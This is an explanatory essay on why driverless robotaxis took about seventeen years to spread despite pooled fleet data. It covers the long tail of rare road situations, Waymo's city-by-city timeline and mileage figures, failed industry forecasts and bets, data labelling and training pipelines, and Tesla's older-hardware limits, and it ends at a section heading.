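# Why robotaxis took so long to arrive although every car's experience was pooled

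## What a robotaxi is, and why pooled data was expected to make it quick

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver in it. The passenger orders one through a phone app and usually sits in the back while software steers, brakes and accelerates. Waymo runs the largest such service in the United States. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and is now a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides in that state, Waymo reported more than 450,000 driverless trips a week across California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas.

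Paid driverless service reached more than ten US cities about seventeen years after Google started its self-driving project in January 2009. Many of the people involved expected it to take less time, partly because a company can pool the experience of all its cars, use it to improve one piece of driving software, and copy that software back into every car. An employer can't do this with human drivers, so on its face pooling should have made progress very fast.

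### The driving task

Engineers usually split driving into perceiving, predicting, planning and acting. When a robotaxi comes up behind a van double-parked on a narrow San Francisco street, its software first has to detect the van, the cyclist beside it and the oncoming car, and work out the distance and speed of each. Waymo equips its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. The company also maps each new area in advance, down to the kerbs and crosswalks. The software compares that map with the sensor readings to find the car's exact position, since a GPS signal can fade.

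Then it has to predict what others will do. Someone may open the van's door and step out, or the cyclist may swing wide to get round the van. The Volpe Center's *Realizing Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016) reports a talk in which Chris Urmson, who led the technical work on Google's project, said that if you drive only by where everybody is at this moment, "you're going to have a bad day". Planning means choosing a path and a speed based on those predictions, for instance waiting until the oncoming car has passed and then edging over the centre line. Acting means turning the plan into movements of the steering, brakes and motor. The software repeats the cycle continually, because the cyclist may do something it did not predict.

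The driving policy, a term from robotics, is the software that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Some policies consist of separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. Others are a single neural network that turns raw sensor data directly into driving actions. *WOD-E2E*, a paper from Waymo's researchers (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), calls this design end-to-end.

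### Supervised and driverless driving

Cars that anyone can buy already do much of this, as long as a person watches. With Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a software package for its customers, a car can change lanes, make turns and follow a route almost anywhere. But Tesla requires the driver to actively supervise and tells owners that the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". A good test, from the plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions*, is that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

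The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver stays engaged. At Level 4, according to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the system does all the driving within a limited service area and needs no human driver. A Level 5 system would do the same on all roads and in all conditions. A robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle, and its service area is the set of streets on which the company allows it to carry passengers. NHTSA says no Level 4 car is on sale to consumers, so the public uses the technology as taxi passengers.

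Supervised miles are driven by the software while a human in the car watches and can take over, and driverless miles are driven by the software with no human in the car able to take over. On driverless miles, staff elsewhere may still answer queries sent by the car or suggest a route when the software is uncertain how to proceed, which is called remote assistance. Waymo calls driverless miles "rider-only", which Victor, Kusano and colleagues define in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system* as driving on public roads with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo had driven 220.6 million rider-only miles by the end of March 2026.

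Supervised and driverless cars pose very different engineering problems. A supervised system can fail now and then because the human will usually catch the error, so its designers can concentrate on ordinary traffic. According to Scale AI's summary of remarks by Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov, a driver-assistance system that handles the average case and leaves the rare ones to the human is much simpler than one that must handle both. If the main computer fails in a supervised car, the driver takes the wheel, whereas a Waymo car has a second computer to bring it to a safe stop, along with backup steering, braking and power.

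A human monitoring the car is not a dependable backup either. Urmson (2016), in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google*, told a US Senate committee that in Google's early tests, employees switched the system on when they reached the freeway and monitored it until their exit. Google found that people could not always be trusted to switch in and out of driving once the car encouraged them to relax. Urmson also cited a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study in which people took up to 17 seconds to take control after an alert. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels more than a quarter of a mile in that time. In 2013 Google decided to build cars that would never need a human to take over.

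### The long tail

With no driver to fall back on, the software has to cope with the long tail, the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. In one recording collected by Xu and colleagues, a scooter falls over just ahead of the car, and the right response is an abrupt manoeuvre that would normally count as bad driving. In another, a flock of birds crosses in front of the windscreen, without the fixed outline that the usual calculation of time to collision needs. Waymo (2026) simulated a broken-down truck blocking the road and facing the wrong way, one of many odd scenes it generated to prepare its software.

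Xu and colleagues put the share of such scenes at less than 0.03% of daily driving. Urmson told the Senate that a typical American adult drives about 13,000 miles a year, so one driver would meet them on at most four of those miles. People mostly manage them despite having so little practice. Part of Urmson's remedy for software in 2016 was that a car should recognise when something doesn't fit any familiar pattern (one of his examples was a bicycle built for half a dozen people) and leave more room.

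Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's project before Urmson, said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sebastian Thrun* episode that a team can build a car in a weekend that handles 90% of everyday driving problems, and that reaching 99% might take a month. Stopping there would still mean a fatal accident every week. Most of the last 1% is fairly easy too, he said, but the remaining hundredth of it is still far too much risk. These numbers are illustrations rather than measurements, but they explain how a car could look nearly finished very early on.

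### Pooled data and the hope of a short road

Every human driver starts from almost nothing, and experienced drivers can't put most of what they know into words for a colleague. A taxi firm with a thousand drivers therefore has a thousand separate stocks of experience, and it loses one whenever a driver retires.

Pooled fleet data is the recordings that a robotaxi company gathers in one place from all its cars and uses to train and test a single driving policy, which every car then runs. When Urmson testified in March 2016, Google's 56 test cars, all with test drivers aboard, had covered 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode. He calculated that a typical adult would take 108 years to drive that far. After each crash, his engineers replayed the event in a simulator with hundreds of variations and sent any resulting change to the whole fleet.

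At a press event in October 2015, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said of the company's cars, "When one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fehrenbacher, 2015, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*). Musk thought that this set Tesla apart from other carmakers, though Fehrenbacher pointed out that Google's cars worked in a similar way. *One Brain to Teach Them All*, a Communications of the ACM article on robots that share a memory over the internet, used Google's cars as its example, explaining that once one of them could get through an intersection, the rest could too.

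Robotics researchers were making the same argument about robots in general. Google's *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (2016) said that a robot learning only from its own experience might take far too long to become useful, whereas networked robots can share their experience instantly. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (2015), the roboticist Gill Pratt counted this kind of sharing among the main forces that could set off explosive growth in the field, although he thought it very difficult to predict when or whether that would happen.

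Driving seemed an especially clear case because engineers can fix software permanently. Brad Templeton argued this in *The paradox on robocar accidents*, written after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. He wrote that people know the rules of safe driving and break them anyway, but when a robocar team finds a mistake, it fixes the cause, and that mistake generally won't happen again. He allowed for exceptions, since software bugs have patterns of their own.

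The timetables of the period were short. In Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), Urmson said his personal motive was to make sure his 11-year-old son would not get a driver's licence in four and a half years. A few months later, Fortune (2015) reported that he had a four-year horizon in mind, while most car executives were predicting a decade or more. It is hard to say how much of the optimism came from pooling, since Google had also done several years of promising test drives. But pooling was the reason to expect progress to speed up.

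### The argument in five premises

Spelled out in full, the case for a short road runs as follows.

1. Every car's experience reaches one learner, and what it learns goes back to every car. The learner is the shared driving policy, together with the engineers and computers that train it.
2. The pooled experience contains the rare situations. Any one car will almost never meet the falling scooter, but a large enough fleet will record it, and probably more than once.
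3. The learner can turn that experience into better driving. A recording of one falling scooter has to improve what the policy does about the next one, on a different street and at a different speed.
4. The company can show that the better driving is safe enough. It has to satisfy itself before it takes the human out of the car, and it has to satisfy regulators and the public too.
5. Once the company has shown this, the system is soon on the road in large numbers. Copying software costs almost nothing, and the premise assumes that the cars, permits, staff and money follow quickly.

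If all five premises hold, and hold quickly, driverless service should spread within a few years of the first fleets collecting data. The conclusion depends on all five. Musk's remark about cars learning together states only premise 1. His 2016 plan for Tesla, quoted by Teslarati, promised a self-driving capability ten times safer than manual driving "via massive fleet learning", which also covers premises 2 and 3. Neither remark covers how anyone would prove the tenfold figure or what would have to happen afterwards.

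It also matters when each premise comes true. A premise that comes true ten years late delays the service for those ten years, just as a false one would. So it is more useful to ask which premise was holding up the service at a given time than which premises were true.

The bottleneck at a given time is the step that sets the pace, so speeding up any other step would not have made service start sooner. Suppose a company already has more recordings than its training methods can use. Doubling the fleet would add recordings but would not bring the opening date forward. The bottleneck is then the learning, and premise 3 is the limiting one. A slow step is not always the bottleneck. For example, a permit that takes a year causes no delay if the software needs two more years of work anyway.

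The main limit on progress can change, because removing one bottleneck exposes the next. Thrun's account of the Stanford team that won a 2005 desert race for driverless cars shows this on a small scale. The team's testers worked through a 160-page booklet of trials and found that the software mistook the rails at railroad crossings, which everyone had thought trivial, for metal barriers. The team's rule was to improve the weakest part, and each repair left another part the weakest.

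A shortage of data can also return. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe self-driving development as a loop. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which yielded better data, and the data improved the technology. They liken this to AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while the cars took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much larger each round of the loop could be than the last. In such a loop, a company may have all the recordings it can use for Phoenix and then run short again when it sends its cars into snow.

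## The dates, from the 2004 desert race to paid driverless rides in 2026

Cars were steering themselves on real roads more than twenty years before Google started its project. Robotaxis took anywhere from five to forty years to arrive, depending on which early drive counts as the beginning and which ride counts as the end, and by some definitions they still haven't arrived. The steps in between are less open to argument, and most have exact dates.

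### Research vehicles and the DARPA races

In 1986 Carnegie Mellon University fitted a Chevrolet van with computers, a camera and a laser scanner and had it follow roads by itself, at first not much faster than a person walks. Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, began his account of self-driving's history with that van in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the general abilities of a person).

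In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on the autobahn outside Munich. In his 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled being in the audience and called the demonstration "monumental". He added that doing well in average cases is different from doing well in unusual ones, and that the unusual cases were delaying deployment. In 1995 two Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a minivan that did about 98% of the steering while they worked the accelerator and brake.

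All of these vehicles had people aboard who could take over. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, then held a race for vehicles with nobody aboard. On 13 March 2004 fifteen vehicles set off on a 142-mile course across the Mojave Desert for a prize of $1 million. Carnegie Mellon's converted Humvee went the furthest, a little over seven miles, before it got stuck on an embankment. DARPA ran the race again on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and Thrun's Stanford team won $2 million with a time of just under seven hours.

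DARPA held its last race on 3 November 2007 in a mock town on a closed air base in Victorville, California. The vehicles had to obey traffic rules while driving among one another and among cars with professional drivers. Eleven teams qualified and six finished. Carnegie Mellon won, with Urmson as its technical leader. The town had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, so it lacked much of what makes driving in a real town hard. Still, in under four years the best vehicles had gone from covering seven miles of desert to driving for hours in traffic, and people who had watched all three races had some reason to expect the remaining progress to come quickly.

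### Google, Waymo and fourteen cities

Google's project began in January 2009 with Thrun in charge and Urmson on the team. One of its early goals was to drive ten difficult Californian routes, each 100 miles long, without a human touching the controls. The team had finished all ten by the autumn of 2010, but it could repeat a route until the car completed it without intervention, which a taxi can't do.

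Five years later, on 20 October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a small Google prototype that had no steering wheel or pedals. It was the first time a member of the public had taken a driverless ride on public roads. The project became Waymo at the end of 2016. In November 2017 Waymo announced that it was testing cars in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat, though at first an employee sat in the back.

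On 5 December 2018 Waymo started charging for rides around Phoenix, but nearly all the cars still had a trained employee at the wheel, and only people Waymo had approved could book one. Brooks put the number of approved people at 400 in May 2019, and wrote that every experimental service in the world still had safety staff in the vehicle. The best single date for the start of a robotaxi service open to all is 8 October 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs.

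San Francisco took longer. Waymo began carrying selected testers there in August 2021, with an employee at the wheel. State regulators allowed it to charge for driverless rides across the city in August 2023, and Waymo dropped its waiting list in June 2024. The trade site EVMagz (2026) dates the San Francisco launch to 2024, though 2021 and 2023 are also defensible. Waymo opened its Los Angeles service to everyone in November 2024.

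In 2025 Waymo added Austin and Atlanta, where passengers book through Uber's app and can state a preference for a Waymo but are not guaranteed one (Brooks, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, 2026). Miami followed in January 2026. On 24 February Waymo opened Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing it to ten metropolitan areas by the Associated Press' count (*Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, 2026). Nashville followed in April. Waymo then opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities according to its announcement, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2 September 2026). Waymo had named Las Vegas alongside those three in July, but did not open it to the public with them.

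Waymo took nearly four years to get from its first fully open city to its second, then added twelve more in a little over two years. Its service areas have grown as well. In November 2025 Waymo announced driverless operation covering the whole strip from San Francisco to San Jose, about 260 square miles. In late October 2026 it added almost that much in one week, across five existing markets (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

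No other company in the United States is close to Waymo. Amazon's Zoox has a vehicle with no steering wheel or other driver controls. At the start of 2026 it offered free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied. Brooks judged Zoox roughly two years behind Waymo. General Motors' Cruise, which once competed with Waymo in San Francisco, suspended its service in late 2023 and closed a year later. Tesla began offering rides in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

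Waymo's larger rivals are in China. Baidu's Apollo Go began charging for rides with no one at the wheel in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, when Waymo's only fully open city was Phoenix. In November 2025 Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at its October peak, and a presence in 22 cities, though it was only testing in some of them. Around the same time Pony.ai reported 961 robotaxis, and WeRide, which also operates in Abu Dhabi, reported about 750. These are the companies' own counts and are a year old. All three firms were growing quickly, so the current numbers are probably much higher. Waymo was not alone in its pace. Baidu, with a different government and cheaper cars, removed the driver from its paid service within two years of Waymo.

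### How fast the driverless miles added up

Counting cities gives a few dozen cars in a new market the same weight as hundreds in Los Angeles. Driverless miles better measure how much the software drives on its own, and Waymo has published a running total. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* dates the first million to January 2023, more than five years after the Chandler tests and 27 months after the public service opened in Phoenix. By then Waymo had driven tens of millions of miles in total on public roads and tens of billions in simulation, so driverless miles were a tiny share of its experience.

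The doubling times in the table below assume steady growth. Each is the number of months between two readings, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by ln of the ratio of the later total to the earlier one. For instance, the total rose by a factor of 1.344 in the three months between September and December 2025, so the doubling time is 3 × 0.693 / 0.296, or 7.0 months.

| Through | Cumulative driverless miles | Average per month since the previous row | Doubling time at that pace |
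|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1 million | | |
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 0.7 million | 3.2 months |
| June 2024 | 22 million | 1.9 million | 4.9 months |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 7.0 million | 5.9 months |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 14.6 million | 7.0 months |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 16.6 million | 8.1 months |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 16.9 million | 10 months |

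Waymo's total miles doubled about every four months over the first 17 months of the series, but over the last six months they were on course to double in nine. Growth usually slows like this when something starts from almost nothing, and Waymo was driving about 25 times as many miles a month in the spring of 2026 as it had in 2023. But its monthly mileage hardly rose between the first and second quarters of 2026, which is surprising for a company opening cities at that rate.

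The slowdown may be partly due to how Waymo counts miles. Its total of 271.3 million is the sum of the miles driven in Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million), so it evidently leaves out Miami, Dallas, Nashville and the other cities that opened in 2026. The true total must be higher and the true slowdown milder, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate by how much.

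Even with that gap, the series bears on the argument about pooled data, because half of the 271.3 million miles came after about the middle of October 2025. If the experience that counts is driving with nobody there to take over, Waymo had very little of it to pool until recently. It opened San Francisco to everyone before it reached 23 million miles, so a large stock of driverless driving wasn't what got the cars that far.

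### Choosing a start and a finish

"About seventeen years" is the time from January 2009 to February 2026, when Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area. Both dates are choices, so the table gives the rounded number of years for other starting points and other definitions of arrival.

| Finish | From Carnegie Mellon's van (1986) | From the first desert race (March 2004) | From Google's project (January 2009) |
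|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect demonstration drive (about 2014) | 28 | 10 | 5 |
| One driverless ride by a member of the public (October 2015) | 29 | 12 | 7 |
| Driverless service open to the public (October 2020) | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ten US metropolitan areas (February 2026) | 40 | 22 | 17 |
| Everywhere (not reached by December 2026) | 40 so far | almost 23 so far | almost 18 so far |

Karpathy told Patel that a friend at Google's project had taken him for a drive around Palo Alto in about 2014, and that nothing went wrong. "I thought it was very close and then it still took a long time", he said. The project had begun in 2009, and at the time of his drive less than a third of the time it would take to reach ten cities had passed.

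The fairest starting date for judging whether pooling should have made things quick is 2009. The university teams before then had one or two vehicles each and no fleet to pool from, so the earlier decades are evidence of how hard driving is but little evidence about sharing experience among cars. The end date is harder to choose. One public ride proves that the software can manage a particular trip on a particular day. The number of cities served is a much better test of the claim that a skill, once a single car had it, would soon be everywhere. By that measure the wait was long, with more than five years between the opening in Phoenix and the tenth metropolitan area.

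Karpathy doesn't think any milestone so far marks the arrival of self-driving. By self-driving he means self-driving at scale, to the point where people no longer have to get a driving licence, and he told Patel that the end was "not near yet". (In 2015 Urmson hoped to reach nearly the same point some decades sooner, early enough that his son would never need a licence.) Karpathy said that Waymo had very few cars, had made its service work by making it uneconomical, and had staff in remote centres whom the passenger doesn't see, so "we haven't actually removed the person". He acknowledged that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's operation, and some of what he said about remote staff was a guess.

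He was right about the size of the fleet. Brooks reproduces an outside tally of roughly 1,800 cars across five cities in August 2025, a couple of months before the interview. Waymo has since expanded to fourteen cities. That weakens his remark about scale but not the one about licences, since in most of the United States a person without a car still can't call a Waymo.

He explains the gap between demonstration and product as a "march of nines". Software that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and each nine takes about the same amount of work as the one before. He said the team got through two nines, or perhaps three, in his five years at Tesla, which would be 20 to 30 months per nine. That is a rough recollection about a company that hadn't yet removed the driver, so the rate shouldn't be applied to Waymo. In Thrun's illustration, 90% takes a weekend and 99%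 takes a month, so each nine takes longer than the last. On either account, a flawless drive is an early milestone, and someone who sees one learns little about how many nines remain.

### What people expected

A project is late only if somebody expected it sooner, and in this case people expected very different things.

Company leaders were the most optimistic, at least in public. Musk predicted in 2015 that Teslas would have complete autonomy by 2017 and regulators' approval a year later. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017. In 2017 he thought people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. In April 2019 he told investors that a million cars with the necessary hardware would be on the road the next year, reliable enough that nobody would need to pay attention. Brooks quotes all four forecasts from an article by the journalist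 Victor Luckerson. None came true on time, and the predicted date kept moving but stayed one to two years away, which should have worried investors.

Musk was not the only executive whose predictions failed. Brooks keeps a list of twenty dated predictions that executives across the industry had made by 2017. In his scorecard for 1 January 2026, eighteen of the dates had passed and none of those predictions had come true, on time or later. Brooks marks strictly, since he considers a car that can ask a remote human for help somewhat short of Level 4. A more generous judge might pass one or two, but most would still fail by any reasonable standard.

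Urmson's public view changed a good deal. By 2019 he ran his own company, Aurora, and was saying that driverless cars would spread over "the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took this as confirmation, from someone who had spent a decade building such cars, that the problem was extremely hard. A reader replied with other interviews from 2018 and 2019 in which Urmson also expected small deployments within five years, and in two of them he spoke of tens of thousands of vehicles. These predictions are consistent, since a technology can begin soon and take decades to spread. Small deployments did arrive within five years, but Waymo, the largest American operator, still had under 2,000 cars in the summer of 2025.

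Sceptics also got dates wrong, by being too pessimistic. They were right to doubt Musk's prediction of a million cars. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, generally an enthusiast for AI, offered to eat the cars if Musk was right, and Brooks correctly predicted that no Tesla taxis would be working without a safety driver on 31 December 2020. But in the same post Brooks doubted that autonomous cars would be on the roads in the next few years, and Waymo opened its Phoenix service 17 months later. The service covered only some suburbs, so Brooks could fairly object that it didn't meet his standard that a taxi ought to go wherever taxis go.

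His longer forecast is easier to judge. On 1 January 2018 he wrote that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Seven years later he conceded that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years ahead of his date. He objected that humans were still in the loop and that the car tended to stop somewhere other than his door. Those are real shortcomings, but they are too minor to justify a forecast that was eight years off.

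### Ten cities

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. That April he put the probability at 60%. He later made about a dozen similar bets, because almost everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours looking into the field, and relied partly on the principle that seven years is a long time and that people extrapolate too confidently from what a technology can't yet do.

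The people who disagreed with Christiano included academics and others in the technology industry, most of whom thought even 50% too high. Three who worked on self-driving cars said 50% seemed crazy. Their doubts are evidence against the common story that the whole field was carried away. Going by Christiano's conversations, the wild optimism was in headlines, in company valuations (which even a modest chance of success could justify) and in what Musk said. A dozen or so conversations aren't a survey, and someone offering to bet on the optimistic side will tend to hear from pessimists. Still, the engineers' private doubts, which are on record, conflict with the dates executives gave in public.

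Christiano lost because by July 2023 only Phoenix clearly qualified. San Francisco was close, but the Waymo and Cruise services there had waiting lists. His probability had fallen below 50% in 2018. Looking back, he thought 30 to 40% would have been a better estimate in 2016, and 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his 60%.

Asked that summer for a new forecast, he gave a median of about two and a half years until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. He stressed that he knew nothing beyond the companies' announcements. To show how tentative the number was, he said he had changed it within a minute of posting it. If the service also had to cover more than half of the commutes within each city, his median was three and a half years. These medians fall at about the end of January 2026 and in early 2027.

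The tenth city's opening date depends on what counts as a city and as open. By Waymo's count in *Ready to Ride* (2026), the tenth metropolitan area opened on 24 February 2026, along with three others. At first, only people who had downloaded the app and received an invitation could ride. Orlando, one of the four, has a large metropolitan area but isn't among the fifty largest cities by population within city limits. If only those fifty count, the tenth was Nashville, which opened in April 2026, also only to people on a list.

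Requiring that anyone can book a ride moves the date much later. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a series of short notices, has Nashville opening to everyone on 25 June. Waymo did the same in Dallas on 4 August and in Houston on 20 August, and then in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa together on 14 October. Counting only the fifty largest cities, the tenth to open to everyone did so on that last date, whether or not Miami had dropped its list by then. (In a notice of 8 July Waymo already wrote of more than ten cities where anyone could download an app and hail a car. Its own later notices show that this was premature.)

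The bet therefore missed by two years and seven months on the loosest reading, and by three years and three months on the strictest. On the loosest reading, reaching ten cities took just under ten years from April 2016, about a third longer than the seven and a quarter Christiano had allowed. His 2023 median forecast was a month early on that reading and about eight and a half months early on the strictest. He came that close even though Cruise, one of the two companies he was relying on, stopped carrying passengers three months after he made the forecast. One good median forecast is weak evidence of skill, but it suggests that by 2023 an outsider could make a fair guess at the pace from public information, which hardly anyone had managed in 2016.

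Some forecasts cannot be judged yet. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in the February announcement that the company was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Brooks predicted in 2018 that even a limited driverless taxi service would not reach 50 US cities before 2028. In January 2026 he thought Waymo very unlikely to prove him wrong, since it would have to double its cities that year and then multiply them by five the next. Waymo has since more than doubled its cities, to 14, and would need about three and a half times that many by the end of 2027 to reach 50.

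## What the fleets pooled, and what copying one policy to every car does

Waymo's cars in all fourteen cities run copies of the same software. Premise 1, that one learner serves every car, therefore seems the easiest of the five to accept, and it mostly holds within a single company. Waymo can change how nearly 4,000 cars drive in a few weeks without bringing any of them into a garage. But much of the cars' experience never reaches the learner, and for most of the seventeen years there was little of it to pool. A shared policy also gives every car the same faults as well as the same skills.

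### From a drive to an update

A robotaxi records data from its cameras, radar and lidar, along with how its software interpreted the scene and what it decided to do. The sensors produce data much faster than a mobile network can carry it, so the company has to choose what to keep, largely by using triggers, which are rules that mark a moment as worth saving. Typical triggers respond to hard braking, a test driver grabbing the wheel, or two sensors disagreeing about whether something is there. The car can send short clips over the air, but it usually uploads long recordings at the depot. Triggers are good at catching surprises but much worse at catching a policy that does the wrong thing smoothly, because nothing about the drive looks unusual.

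A recording usually has to be labelled, for instance with a box around every car and cyclist, before the software that recognises objects can learn from it. Companies used to pay people to do most of this by hand. Large programs in data centres now do much of it, and they can use the whole recording, including what happened a few seconds later, which the car could not see at the time. People still have to label strange scenes, so the rare cases that matter most tend to take the longest.

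Learning how to drive needs less labelling, because a human driver's own path through the scene can serve as the right answer. Even so, much of the driving is never used for training. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at Waymo to predict eleven seconds of traffic from the previous five. The researchers sampled 30-second pieces from nearly 6 million drives and filtered out duplicates and uninformative stretches, which left 5.6 million miles, all driven by Waymo's test drivers. They excluded the software's own driving as a quality measure, at a time when Waymo had well over 22 million driverless miles. Waymo's commercial models may train on more data.

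The study's dataset is also smaller than its 541 million training examples suggest, because the examples overlap. Each is a 16-second window, moved along a 30-second piece of recording in steps of 1.5 seconds, so neighbouring examples share 14.5 seconds. The models' input was a list of positions, speeds and sizes that other software had already worked out, along with road lines and traffic lights, but no camera images. If that software missed a dog in the original recording, the dog would be missing from the training data too.

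Once engineers have trained a new version, they test it on old recordings and simulated scenes, then on the road, and release it to the fleet in stages. This takes weeks even when nothing goes wrong. According to Waymo's recall notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. Later that year Waymo released an urgent correction ahead of its normal schedule, and the last car received it 18 days after the company's safety committee approved it.

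### How small the pool was

Google announced in October 2010 that its seven cars had driven 140,000 miles. Together they had averaged about 1,500 miles a week over the 21 months since the project began. By 2015 Google had around 50 cars and was driving 10,000 to 15,000 miles a week, according to its monthly reports. Waymo's total then rose from 10 million miles in October 2018 to 20 million in January 2020, or roughly 150,000 a week, with a fleet of about 600. For 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) uses Bloomberg figures to count at least 3,800 robotaxis, and Waymo's published driverless miles for the second quarter average 3.9 million a week.

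Urmson says a typical American adult drives 13,000 miles a year, or 250 miles a week. Dividing a fleet's weekly mileage by 250 gives the equivalent number of ordinary drivers.

| Around | Cars | Miles a week | Ordinary drivers covering the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 | 1,500 | 6 |
| 2015 | 50 | 10,000 to 15,000 | 40 to 60 |
| 2020 | 600 | 150,000 | 600 |
| 2026 | at least 3,800 | 3.9 million | about 16,000 |

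The first three rows are nearly all supervised miles. The last counts only driverless miles in five markets, so it is too low. Still, when Musk and others were talking in 2015 about cars that all learn together, Google's whole fleet was gathering about as much driving experience as the adults on one residential street. Tesla's customers were already driving far more than Google's fleet. The pooling argument correctly described what a large fleet could do, but Google's fleet was small.

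Waymo's recall filings show the growth since then, because the company owns its cars and has to state how many each recall covers. The filings covered 444 cars at the end of 2023, 672 in June 2024 according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), 3,067 in the autumn of 2025 and 3,871 in May 2026, an almost ninefold rise in 29 months. These counts include every car able to drive without a human, whether or not it was carrying passengers yet, which probably explains why they are higher than the outside tally of 1,800 for August 2025.

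The companies didn't pool their recordings with one another, because each regards its data as an advantage over the rest. If they had, a fleet of only fifty cars might have been less of a handicap. Waymo has released samples for researchers, but the collection with the falling scooter holds only about 4,000 short recordings, compared with the 59.8 million pieces that Baniodeh and colleagues trained on. When General Motors closed Cruise, it kept the technology for its own driver-assistance work. So Waymo, Cruise and Zoox each had to learn separately how to handle San Francisco's double-parked vans. Recall filings are one of the few exceptions. An engineer at Zoox can read exactly what caused a Waymo car's error, though the filing doesn't include the recording.

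### New sensors and old computers

Recordings also become less useful when a company changes its cars. Google began with Toyota Priuses and moved on to Lexus SUVs. Waymo fitted its fourth generation of equipment to Chrysler minivans, its fifth to the electric Jaguars that came into use from 2020, and its sixth to a van from the Chinese maker Zeekr. Between the fifth and the sixth, it went from 29 cameras to 13 and from five lidars to four. A network that has learned to recognise pedestrians in images from one camera, at one height and resolution, does worse with images from another. When Waymo introduced the fifth generation in March 2020, it had driven nearly all of its 20 million miles with older sensors.

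Old data loses only some of its value when the sensors change. A record of each cyclist's path and speed, the kind Baniodeh and colleagues used, stays useful whichever lidar tracked the cyclist. New sensors disrupt learning to perceive more than learning to predict what people will do next. A fully end-to-end policy doesn't separate the two, so a change of cameras probably affects it more.

Tesla has had trouble getting the trained policy back onto its cars. In 2016 the company told buyers that every car it was making had the hardware for full self-driving, and it sold the software for up to $15,000 on that basis (Electrek (2026)). In April 2026 Musk conceded that about 4 million cars with Hardware 3 computers would need new computers and cameras before they could drive unsupervised (Quartz (2026)). At the shareholder meeting that December he blamed a fault in the chip, saying that a component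 designed by another company had cut its memory bandwidth to an eighth of its successor's, instead of the third Tesla had planned for (WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026)).

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read stored numbers, and a driving policy is a very large set of them. Tesla's published figure for the newer chip is 224 gigabytes a second, and the older chip has an eighth of that, or 28. Suppose the computer has to read the whole policy 20 times a second to keep up with traffic. The policy can then be no larger than 1.4 gigabytes on the older chip and 11.2 on the newer one, so a better policy that is larger than 1.4 gigabytes can't run on the older chip. The rate of 20 is only an illustration, but the newer chip's limit is eight times the older one's at any rate.

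Tesla now runs version 15 of its driving software on cars with the newer computer and a cut-down version 14, which it calls Lite, on older cars. Musk neither promised version 15 for the older cars nor ruled it out. He announced no replacement computers, only a discount on a new Tesla for owners of the software. The practical loss is limited because, by one estimate, only about 300,000 of the 4 million owners of older cars had bought the software, and the newer cars still need a supervising driver. But Tesla's case for pooling rested on the size of its customer fleet, and a large part of that fleet can't run the best policy it helped to train.

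### A repair reaches every car

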